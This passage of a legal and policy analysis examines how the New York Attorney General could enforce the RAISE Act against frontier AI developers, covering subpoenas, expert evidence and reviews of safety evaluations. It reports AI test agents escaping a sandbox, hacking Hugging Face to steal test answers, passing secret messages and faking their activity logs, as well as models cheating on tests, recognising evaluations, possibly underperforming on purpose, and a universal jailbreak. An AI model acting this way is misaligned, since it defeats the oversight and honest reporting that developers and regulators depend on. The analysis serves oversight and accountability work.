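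James wrote to Instacart on 8 January 2026. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a company to tell customers clearly, next to the price, when an algorithm has used their personal data to set it. According to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document “Price Experiments”* (2026), the office gave Instacart three weeks to describe every price experiment, including its dates, how the company assigned customers to groups, which prices it changed, whether it used customer data and how the total bill changed. It also asked for the company's agreements with named retailers and brands, and for screenshots of what customers saw from the first price to the final purchase. Instacart replied that it believed it fully complied with the law and looked forward to answering the questions (Godoy, 2026, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information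 About Price Tests*). Subscription Insider's account of the letter does not name the bureau, so another part of the office may have led the inquiry.

The requests were well chosen because the shoppers' test could show that prices differed, but the reason would be in the company's records. Suppose 1,000 customers saw a box of cereal at $4.00 and another 1,000 saw it at $4.92. If Instacart had assigned customers at random, the two groups should have a similar mix of addresses, incomes and past purchases. If the people paying $4.92 came mostly from a few neighbourhoods, the algorithm was probably using addresses or something closely linked to them. A data scientist in the Research and Analytics Department could make this comparison with the right records.

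Even random assignment might not settle the legal question. The law counts data linked to a person's device as personal data, and companies often use a device or account number to keep a customer in the same group. Subscription Insider warned other companies that calling something an experiment might therefore not protect them. The office would need people who could work out exactly how the software used that number, and lawyers who could argue what that use meant under the law.

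The office could investigate an AI developer in much the same way. If outside researchers found that a released model could do something its developer had reported it could not, the office could demand the developer's test records. But a demand letter mainly shows that the office knows what to ask for. The Instacart inquiry would be much stronger evidence of technical skill if the office published its own analysis of the company's experiments.

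### The 2024 symposium on generative AI

James has been open about wanting outside advice on AI. On 12 April 2024 her office held a private symposium, *The Next Decade of Generative AI*, at Cornell Tech in New York City. 100 Percent Bronx's *Attorney General James Works to Protect New Yorkers as Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024) lists the participants as the office's officials and leading academics, policymakers, advocates and industry representatives. The Asian American Bar Association of New York also sent two of its leaders (AABANY 2024).

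The office published a report on the discussions that August. According to CoinGeek, the symposium was meant to help the office develop strategies for reducing AI's risks while keeping New York at the forefront of the technology. James said the event had brought together "government and industry experts" to produce plans and next steps, as quoted in NY1's *N.Y. AG report outlines benefits, risks of AI ahead of potential regulation* (2024).

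The office consulted outsiders when it was forming its views on AI policy, as most public bodies would, so the symposium is only weak evidence about whether it thought it lacked technical staff. The subjects NY1 listed were misinformation, data privacy, automated decisions and health care, which are closer to the office's consumer work than to the catastrophic risks in the RAISE Act. That is understandable, because the legislature did not pass the Act until June 2025. A symposium is also a poor substitute for a specialist on staff. Staff can learn there why testing a model is difficult, but an investigator may need months of help with one developer's records.

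### Which skills are missing

The table sorts the investigations by the main skill they required and separates the office's own work from what it got from others.

| Skill | Investigations | What the office did | What others supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and network testing | Mobile apps, 2018; website tracking, 2024 | Tested apps and privacy controls | Earlier research on the app flaw; website owners' investigations and fixes |
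| Data analysis | Fake FCC comments, 2021; credential stuffing, 2022 | Classified comments; compiled 1.1 million compromised accounts | Companies' internal records; help from other prosecutors; logins that attackers had already tried |
| Security review | EyeMed, OrthopedicsNY and other breach settlements | Judged whether companies' precautions were adequate | In some cases, other states' investigators |
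| AI and algorithms | Voting chatbots, 2024; Instacart, 2026 | Asked chatbots questions; demanded records of price experiments | The shopping study that led to the Instacart letter |

The office has shown the most skill in data analysis and the least in machine learning. In these investigations, it asked chatbots questions as any customer could. It did not report training a model, measuring how much better tools improved a model's performance, or examining a developer's records of a dangerous capability evaluation. It also did not judge any question of biology or chemistry, which would matter if a developer had tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

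Some existing skills would carry over. Staff who understand breaches, for example, might notice that the practice networks in a hacking test looked nothing like the systems criminals attack. The investigations don't rule out that someone in the office knows how to test a model, since that person may never have had a case that called for it. But before the RAISE Act, the office had little reason to develop that skill, and a new employee would have had few chances to learn it there.

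### How the office obtains outside expertise

The office can hire consultants and expert witnesses. The cryptocurrency specialist it sought in 2025 would have worked with outside experts on complex cases, so the office ordinarily plans for such help. Open Book New York, the State Comptroller's public database of state contracts, lists vendors and amounts and is the best place to look for the office's spending on consultants. A listing may not identify the case, though, and the announcements of the investigations above do not include consultants' fees.

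Suppose a model testing expert charges $500 an hour and spends six 40-hour weeks reading a developer's records, repeating some of its tests and writing a report. The bill would be $120,000, a little more than the $115,228 a year that the office offered its data scientist. An employee would be much cheaper if the office expects several RAISE Act investigations a year, but a consultant makes more sense if it expects one every few years, particularly as testing methods change quickly and an employee with no cases would fall behind. The office also has to know enough to choose a good consultant, and many of the people best qualified to criticise one developer's tests may have worked for that developer or a rival.

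A settlement can make the company pay for technical expertise. A breach settlement with the health care provider Refuah required it to have an independent assessor examine the security of its whole network within a year and to send the Attorney General the results within two weeks of completion, DataGuidance reported. The New York Attorney General's Office said the provider planned to invest a total of $1.2 million in protecting patient data, which presumably includes the assessment and much else. The October 2024 settlement with Albany ENT & Allergy Services went further by requiring assessments every year, according to Mondaq's *New York AG Settles Enforcement Action With ENT*.

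The office could ask an AI developer for something similar, such as having an outside evaluator test its next model before release. The office would get expert work without hiring anyone. But because the company arranges the assessment, the assessor may go easy on it in the hope of repeat business, unless the settlement gives the office a say in choosing the assessor. The assessment also comes only after the company has agreed to settle, so it cannot help the office discover or prove the original violation.

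The office also shares work with other states. In July 2026, James and 42 other attorneys general announced an $18 million settlement with the genetic testing company 23andMe over a breach that exposed the data of nearly seven million people (Israel, 2026, *Attorney General James secures $18M settlement with 23andMe over 2023 data breach*). A large group can divide up the documents and split the cost of an expert, although the announcement gave no details of how these states shared the work. The RAISE Act is a New York law, so other states would have reason to join a case under it only if the same conduct also broke their own laws or they expected to learn something useful.

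New York's Department of Financial Services is a more obvious partner. In November 2024 it and the Attorney General reached a joint $11.3 million settlement with the insurers GEICO and Travelers over data breaches (DataGuidance, *AG and NYDFS secure $11.3M from two insurance companies over data breaches*). The department has its own cybersecurity regulation for the companies it supervises, so both offices had experience to contribute. DIGIT is part of the department, so the Attorney General's office already has a working relationship with DIGIT's parent agency. But that case was about protecting customers' data, and DIGIT is too new to have a record of judging AI tests.

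Finally, the office has benefited from work that others did for their own reasons. Security researchers published the app flaw years before the office tested for it, and consumer groups ran the Instacart study. Companies also did much of the diagnosis themselves after the office told them about a problem. The 13 website owners had good reason to cooperate because correcting a few tags is cheap. An AI developer has less reason, because admitting that its tests were too weak might force it to add safeguards that customers dislike and would give the office evidence for a penalty. Outside researchers can test models that are already on the market, but they usually can't see how the developer tested a model before releasing it. The office will have to get those records itself and find someone who can judge them.

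## What the Attorney General must prove under the RAISE Act

How much technical skill a RAISE Act case needs will depend on what the Attorney General accuses a developer of doing. Under section 1427 of the General Business Law, on the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) page, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires, makes a false or misleading statement that the Act bans, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not comply with its own frontier AI framework.

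Section 1427 sets penalties only for large frontier developers, so in any penalty case under that section the Attorney General's office must show that the defendant is one. The best-known companies would have little reason to dispute this, but a company near the threshold might. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the office would have to use another law against them.

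A data scientist could settle most disputes about computing power from the company's usage logs. For example, 20,000 chips that each average 10^15 operations a second would pass the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations after about 58 days. A 50-day training run on those chips would fall short, but the Act also counts later fine-tuning, so ten days of fine-tuning on the same chips would put the model over the threshold.

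The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day. The Act contains no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that breaks the same promise with three models has committed one violation or three. If it has committed three, the maximum is $7 million.

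### Missing or inadequate documents

A missing document is the easiest violation to prove. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, so a lawyer can look for them on the developer's website and confirm that each report appeared no later than the model. The lawyer would also have to search the developer's other publications, because a developer may include the same information in a larger document such as a system card, the technical summary many companies publish with a new model.

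Deciding whether a document is "compliant" can be harder. Section 1421 (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. A lawyer could see that a framework left out one of these subjects. But if the framework covered thresholds in a single vague paragraph, the office might need an evaluation specialist to explain what a competent tester would expect to find there. DIGIT can write regulations to implement the Act, and a regulation on the contents of frameworks would make such cases simpler.

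A developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer could make a series of small updates, none of which it considers substantial, and end up with a much more capable model that has no report of its own. To show that this had happened, someone would have to compare the versions.

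The documents that developers must send to DIGIT are easier to track, because DIGIT will know whether they have arrived. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with DIGIT, a large frontier developer must send it a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A developer that made no assessment may have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warned that laws like this encourage companies to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, unless the laws also set minimum requirements. New York partly guards against this by requiring each developer to describe in a framework how it assesses internal risks, and to follow that framework.

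A developer must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists failure to file among the violations the Attorney General can pursue. But section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) also lets DIGIT impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, so the Attorney General may be able to leave these cases to DIGIT.

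### False or misleading statements

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The ban isn't limited to the documents the Act requires, so it could presumably cover an interview or a blog post.

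The Act makes an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Because the exception requires both, the office could overcome it by showing that a statement was unreasonable, even if everyone at the company believed it. The Act does not specify which side has to prove the exception, so the office should probably prepare to disprove it.

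In the hypothetical cyberattack test, the developer reported that its model had retrieved 4 of 40 files, well short of the threshold of 20. Suppose the office finds a message from an engineer telling a manager that the model retrieved 26 files when it had ten tries at each network. A lawyer could build a case around that message, with a data scientist to confirm the numbers. If nobody at the company had given the model more than one try, the office would have to argue that a reasonable tester would have. The analysts and data scientists the office has recruited could not easily make that argument, because it depends on knowing how experienced people test models.

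The definition of catastrophic risk gives developers another defence, because it covers only foreseeable and material risks. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, said that these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly consider immaterial or unforeseeable. A developer could say that it left out a test result because the result was irrelevant to a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General's office would then have to prove that the result was relevant, which could require an expert in cybersecurity or biology as well as one in model testing.

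### Unreported incidents

To prove that a developer failed to report an incident, the office must show that the incident met the Act's definition and that the developer missed the 72-hour deadline. The deadline depends on what the developer knew, and lawyers are used to establishing who knew what, and when, from messages and meeting notes.

Proving that an incident meets the definition is harder. If the incident caused actual harm, police, hospitals or insurers would usually have recorded it, but the Attorney General's office would still have to link the harm to the model. If the incident was instead a model deceiving its developer, the office would almost certainly need a specialist.

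### Failure to follow the framework

The office can also seek a penalty when a developer breaks a commitment in its own framework. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so an honest misreading of the framework is not a defence here, although a court might consider it when deciding how severe the violation was.

The developer also chose the threshold. If a framework commits the developer to a safeguard for any model that retrieves 20 files, the office has to prove only that the model reached that threshold under the framework's testing method and that the safeguard was missing, not that the model is dangerous.

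This ground works best when the framework is specific. If the framework commits a developer to giving the model ten tries at each network, a lawyer can show from the logs that the developer gave it only one. If the framework requires only "appropriate" testing, the office again needs an expert on what is appropriate. Developers write their own frameworks, so they have some incentive to be vague, and the requirement for detail only partly offsets that incentive.

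The office must also establish which version of the framework applied. A developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If it changed the framework on the day it released a model, the public might see only the old version for another month. The office would need the company's internal records to learn when the change took effect and whether it was made to suit the model's test results.

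| Ground for a penalty | Main facts to prove | Main records | Who could establish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate document | The Act required the document, and it was absent, late or incomplete | Developer's website, release dates, DIGIT's files | A lawyer; a specialist if the dispute is about detail or a "substantial" change |
| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially misleading, and either dishonest or unreasonable | Public statements, full test results, internal messages | A lawyer if internal records contradict it; otherwise a specialist |
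| Unreported incident | The event met the definition, and the deadline passed | Incident logs, timestamped messages, DIGIT's files | A lawyer and a data scientist for harm and timing; a specialist for deception by a model |
| Failure to follow framework | The developer made a commitment and did not keep it | The framework in force, test logs, release decisions | A lawyer or data scientist if the commitment is specific; a specialist if it is vague |

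### How the office would get test records

The developer holds most of the records in the table. Section 1427 lets the Attorney General sue for penalties but gives the office no power to demand those records. The office would have to use its general powers, which the RAISE Act leaves in place because, under section 1424, it does not limit rights or remedies under existing law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

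The most useful of these powers is in section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which the office has long used against businesses. It lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business and to order restitution and damages. It also lets the office issue subpoenas before it sues, so it could demand test logs and question staff under oath while deciding whether it had a case. A developer could ask a court to cancel a subpoena, but the office would generally need to show only some basis for the investigation and that the records were relevant to it. If the developer had misled customers, the office could also sue under section 349 of the General Business Law, which bans deceptive business practices.

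These laws could also make up for the modest penalties. The office could argue that a developer that repeatedly breaks its framework is engaging in persistent illegality, and ask a court to order it to run the tests it promised. The developer might reply that the legislature intended penalties to be the only remedy for violating the RAISE Act, but the office would have a strong answer in section 1424.

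A subpoena is useful only if the records still exist. The Act's five-year retention rule covers only what a developer redacts from its published documents, not the logs of every test. Unless its own framework or another law required it to keep them, a developer could delete the logs of the runs in which its model scored highest long before anyone started to investigate.

Other attorneys general have already tried to prevent this kind of loss. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, not including New York, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve its records and warning that courts could impose sanctions if it destroyed them. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026)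 published, listed eleven kinds of material, including records of every evaluation in which OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, its policies for running evaluations safely, and any staff complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards.

The list would be a good starting point for a New York subpoena, though the attorneys general wrote it for a break-in. To check whether a test was too weak, the office should also ask how many tries the model had, which prompts and tools it used, and what happened in the runs the developer left out of its report. The volume of records could be a problem. The letter cited a news report in which people familiar with OpenAI's practices said its evaluations produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. State staff with less experience would presumably struggle more.

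California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August, served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and sued it on 16 November. He accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Deception and public nuisance are long-established legal claims that don't depend on a special law for frontier AI. Alabama's attorney general had also issued a subpoena over the hack on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). New York could investigate a developer in much the same way.

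### What DIGIT passes on

The office also has to learn that there is something to investigate. Developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to DIGIT, not to the Attorney General. Under section 1422, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, DIGIT "shall consider" passing these on to the Attorney General "as appropriate". DIGIT may therefore decide not to share them, and it can take into account any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

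The incident reports may not contain much, because DIGIT's reporting form has to cover only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A lawyer could use such a report to decide whether to send a subpoena, but it would not be enough for an expert to judge what went wrong. Members of the public can also report incidents, but DIGIT has no duty to review those reports. Developers' incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, so outside researchers could not use it to obtain them and point out problems.

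The December 2025 text, since repealed, would have required developers to make unredacted versions of their safety protocols available to the Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The office must now read the published framework, with any redactions, and subpoena the rest if it wants it.

DIGIT could close some of this gap with a regulation. Section 1429 (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) lets DIGIT consider requiring more information after an incident and having developers send it their frameworks. The office and DIGIT could also agree that DIGIT will forward every incident report, since the Act leaves forwarding to DIGIT's discretion.

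Without such an agreement, the office will probably depend on outsiders for many of its leads. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California's similar law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group wanted a stricter federal law, but its criticism also applies to New York. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes a more favourable view of the California law. It describes an approach in which companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that government can check. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem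 for this to work.

### Expert testimony and the Frye standard

If a case went to trial and depended on an evaluation specialist, the developer would probably try to keep that person's testimony out. Under the Frye standard, which comes from a 1923 federal appeals case, New York courts admit expert evidence from a novel scientific method only if specialists in the field generally accept the method. Federal courts now use a different test, in which the judge weighs the method's reliability more directly. In New York, the judge may hold a hearing on acceptance before trial, and the office would have to show that specialists generally accept the method.

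Dangerous capability evaluations are only a few years old, and testers still disagree about how to run them, but some testimony about them should be admissible. A data scientist who calculated how much of a score of 4 out of 40 might be luck would be using ordinary statistics. An expert who gave the model ten tries and watched it retrieve 26 files would mainly be reporting what happened. New York courts generally don't apply the Frye standard to opinions based on an expert's own experience, so a former tester might be able to describe how careful testers usually work.

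An opinion that the developer's test was too weak to rule out a catastrophe would be harder to get admitted. It would require an accepted way to tell how much elicitation is enough and how a score on practice networks translates into real-world danger. Many specialists would agree that one try is too few, but they might not agree on whether the right number is five or fifty.

Two cases about DNA software give some idea of how New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, might approach this. In *People v. Williams* (2020), it ruled that a trial judge should have held a Frye hearing on a program developed by New York City's medical examiner, and it was concerned that no one else used the program. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), it accepted a commercial program, although the company kept the source code secret and its staff had helped write many of the supporting studies. Outside scientists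 had also tested that program, and other laboratories used it. An evaluation that one AI company had designed and kept to itself would look more like the first program. The Attorney General would do better to rely on tests for which several independent groups had published results.

The Frye standard could also help the office. A developer that defends a release decision with its own unpublished evaluation might have to show that other specialists accept the method. Both sides would then have a reason to avoid a hearing, and the bureau already settles most of its data breach cases. The standard may therefore matter mostly in settlement negotiations, where an office without a credible expert would have less leverage.

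### The Midas Project complaint

An early dispute under California's SB 53 involved both legal and technical questions. The law took effect in January 2026 and, like the RAISE Act, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

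Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Altman had said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

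OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that its internal experts had confirmed this, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

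The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. News accounts of his November lawsuit against OpenAI focus on the Hugging Face hack, so the complaint seems to have ended without a public ruling on who was right.

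In New York, the office could bring the same case as a failure to follow the framework. Its lawyers would start by establishing what the framework meant on the day of the release. If it required the safeguards for every high-risk model, the case would be simple, because OpenAI itself had classified the model as high-risk. The office would need records showing that the safeguards were absent, but it would not have to run any tests. It could also ask whether OpenAI's explanation in the safety report was a material change to the framework, which the New York law would require OpenAI to publish with a justification.

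If OpenAI's reading was right, the office would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. It would need to obtain the proxy evaluations and the internal experts' advice, then find someone to explain whether the proxies were good enough and why. The Frye standard would be a serious obstacle, because OpenAI's position was that no definitive test existed. The office would have good reason to concentrate on the wording of the framework, where its staff are strongest.

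A charge that OpenAI had misled the public about its compliance would be weaker. Even if the company had misread its framework, it could argue that its statements were based on an honest and reasonable reading, and the exception for such statements might protect it.

### The 2026 break-ins during tests

It is less clear that the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with the usual safety filters turned off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, which let them reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

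California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. California's definition of a critical safety incident is identical to New York's, as Arnold and Llerena note. Snow's view would therefore carry some weight in New York, but it would not bind DIGIT or the courts.

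Nobody has reported a death or injury from the hack, so it could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The office would have to prove that the model deceived its developer, that this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and that it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the deception was arguable but unproven, because the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence came in late August. According to Mission Local, researchers at the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, to whom OpenAI had given limited access, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Falsifying a log that the developer relies on for monitoring looks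 like deception on almost any reading. Snow spoke before this report came out.

The exception for evaluations is also narrow. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) page limits it to evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception does not seem to cover it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena reached a conclusion similar to the one here, and theirs seems the better reading.

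The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the hack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. The office could answer that the Act lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and that these models did both at once. It would still need an expert to explain how much the hack raised the risk and relative to what baseline. There is no established method for measuring this, so the testimony could fail under the Frye standard. The office might reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have reported the hack and still decide not to bring the case.

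Even when the 72 hours began could be difficult to establish. OpenAI connected the hack to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected it, but the company has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The outside researchers could not resolve this because OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated. A subpoena from the Attorney General would not be subject to those limits.

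The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon after OpenAI did, and that none of them triggered California's law. A break-in without deception would be even harder to treat as a critical safety incident. For example, if staff connected a test environment to the internet by mistake and a model entered a real company's systems without hiding anything from its developer, the case would not meet New York's definition unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous.

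A claim that the developer broke its framework may suit such cases better, since it requires no proof of deception or increased risk. The framework a developer publishes must cover its internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. If the developer promised to cut test environments off from the internet and check them before each run, a lawyer could prove a breach with the network logs and the help of a technically competent analyst. The office would again need a specialist if the developer had promised only to take reasonable care.

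## What studies show about checking a safety evaluation

An examiner working for the Attorney General can check the records of a developer's safety evaluation by comparing what the developer published with its logs, framework and internal messages. The examiner can also judge the method by deciding whether a competent tester would trust the result, or repeat the test by running the model again on the same tasks or better ones.

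In the hypothetical cyberattack test, someone checking the records would find a score of 4 out of 40 from one try at each network. Someone judging the method would object that one try is too few, and someone repeating the test with ten tries would find that the model passes the threshold. A lawyer or an analyst could check the records, but judging the method and repeating the test require experience with evaluations.

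Much of the public evidence about such reviews comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR has reviewed several of the risk reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written about its own systems. Anthropic agreed to those reviews, so they probably show how a review goes when the developer is unusually cooperative.

### Whether the developer ran the test it reported

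METR (2026) found a clerical error while reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. It based this partly on a survey about how people used the model, but its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a negative one. A paralegal could have caught the error, but only with access to the original answers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on other unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of faster progress.

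METR's other objections required more expertise. It thought that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also noted that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility that Anthropic had left out of its argument.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. But it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A safety claim can therefore be true but poorly supported. The Attorney General could encounter such a claim, and a judge might be reluctant to impose a large penalty on a developer whose model turned out to be harmless.

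Transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what a model did, are also useful because they can show whether it cheated. In the cyberattack test, for example, a model might score a point without breaking into anything if it finds a copy of the hidden file that the testers left somewhere by mistake. METR used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out as it worked and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The Attorney General's office could probably use AI the same way to read logs that are too long for its staff, but someone would have to check a sample by hand.

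OpenAI also answered METR's "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to check whether the test results could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident in the results. The office could ask a developer's staff similar questions under oath.

### Which model the developer tested

Developers often test an early version of a model and then keep training it, so the results may not apply to the version they release. The cleanest check is a hash, a short code that is computed from the model's weights and changes if any of them change. If the test log and the release record contain the same hash, the developer tested the model it released. Without a hash, a reviewer has to piece the history together from dates and internal names, which may mean little to an outsider. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, identifies one model only as "Model 2".

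Outside evaluators often have to take the developer's word on this point. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information supplied by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days, ran only a few tests itself and described the assessment as preliminary. Its tests might have exposed a large mismatch between the model's performance and the reported scores, but it would have struggled to repeat all 212 benchmarks in that time.

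### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation can change a score a lot for little money. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues studied how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an AI agent on a set of hacking exercises in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). With eight hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, they raised the agent's performance by more than 40 per cent relative to its baseline. Renting the chip for that long would probably cost less than $100.

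An improvement of 40 per cent would raise the hypothetical score from 4 files to between 5 and 6, still far below the threshold of 20. If the developer had reported 15 files, the same improvement would raise the score to 21, above the threshold. A reviewer should therefore worry most about elicitation when the reported score is close to the threshold, and a lawyer can at least see how close it is. But the 40 per cent figure comes from one set of fairly simple exercises, so someone with experience would have to judge how much more another model could do on a harder test.

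Reviewers are most useful before the developer has finished testing. In October 2025, METR published recommendations on the experiments OpenAI had used to assess gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. An enforcer will usually see a test only after release, when it can object to the method but can't improve it.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one test transcript and one real one, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about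 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison score was 0.92.

Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it. The researchers asked the models directly, so their results do not show how often a model thinks about being tested unprompted, or whether it then hides what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

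A score alone cannot rule out that a model deliberately did badly. A reviewer can look for signs of this in the written reasoning in the model's transcripts. METR read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The office would miss this evidence if it asked a developer only for scores.

### What the score shows about the threshold

Even a well-run test can leave a wide range of possible answers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, discusses an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

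Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 24 hours. A developer could truthfully report an estimate of half the threshold, even if the data were also consistent with almost three times the threshold. A data scientist at the Attorney General's office could find this problem by asking for the interval. Deciding what the developer should have done would be harder, because a framework may not specify whether the threshold applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range.

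The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had sometimes guessed how long they would take a person. The test was also nearly saturated, as the model could already do most of it. A saturated test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

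The hypothetical cyberattack test is an easier case because a stronger model could still score higher. Even with ten tries at each network, the model would miss about 14 of the 40 files. As models improve, developers will more often have to argue that a model is safe even though it passes nearly every test. The reviewer must then judge the developer's reasoning, and the score will be much less useful.

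### Whether the safeguard was in place

If a model reaches a threshold, the reviewer must also confirm that the developer applied the promised safeguard and that it worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert red teaming, or trying to defeat a system's defences, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that could get round the safeguards in general.

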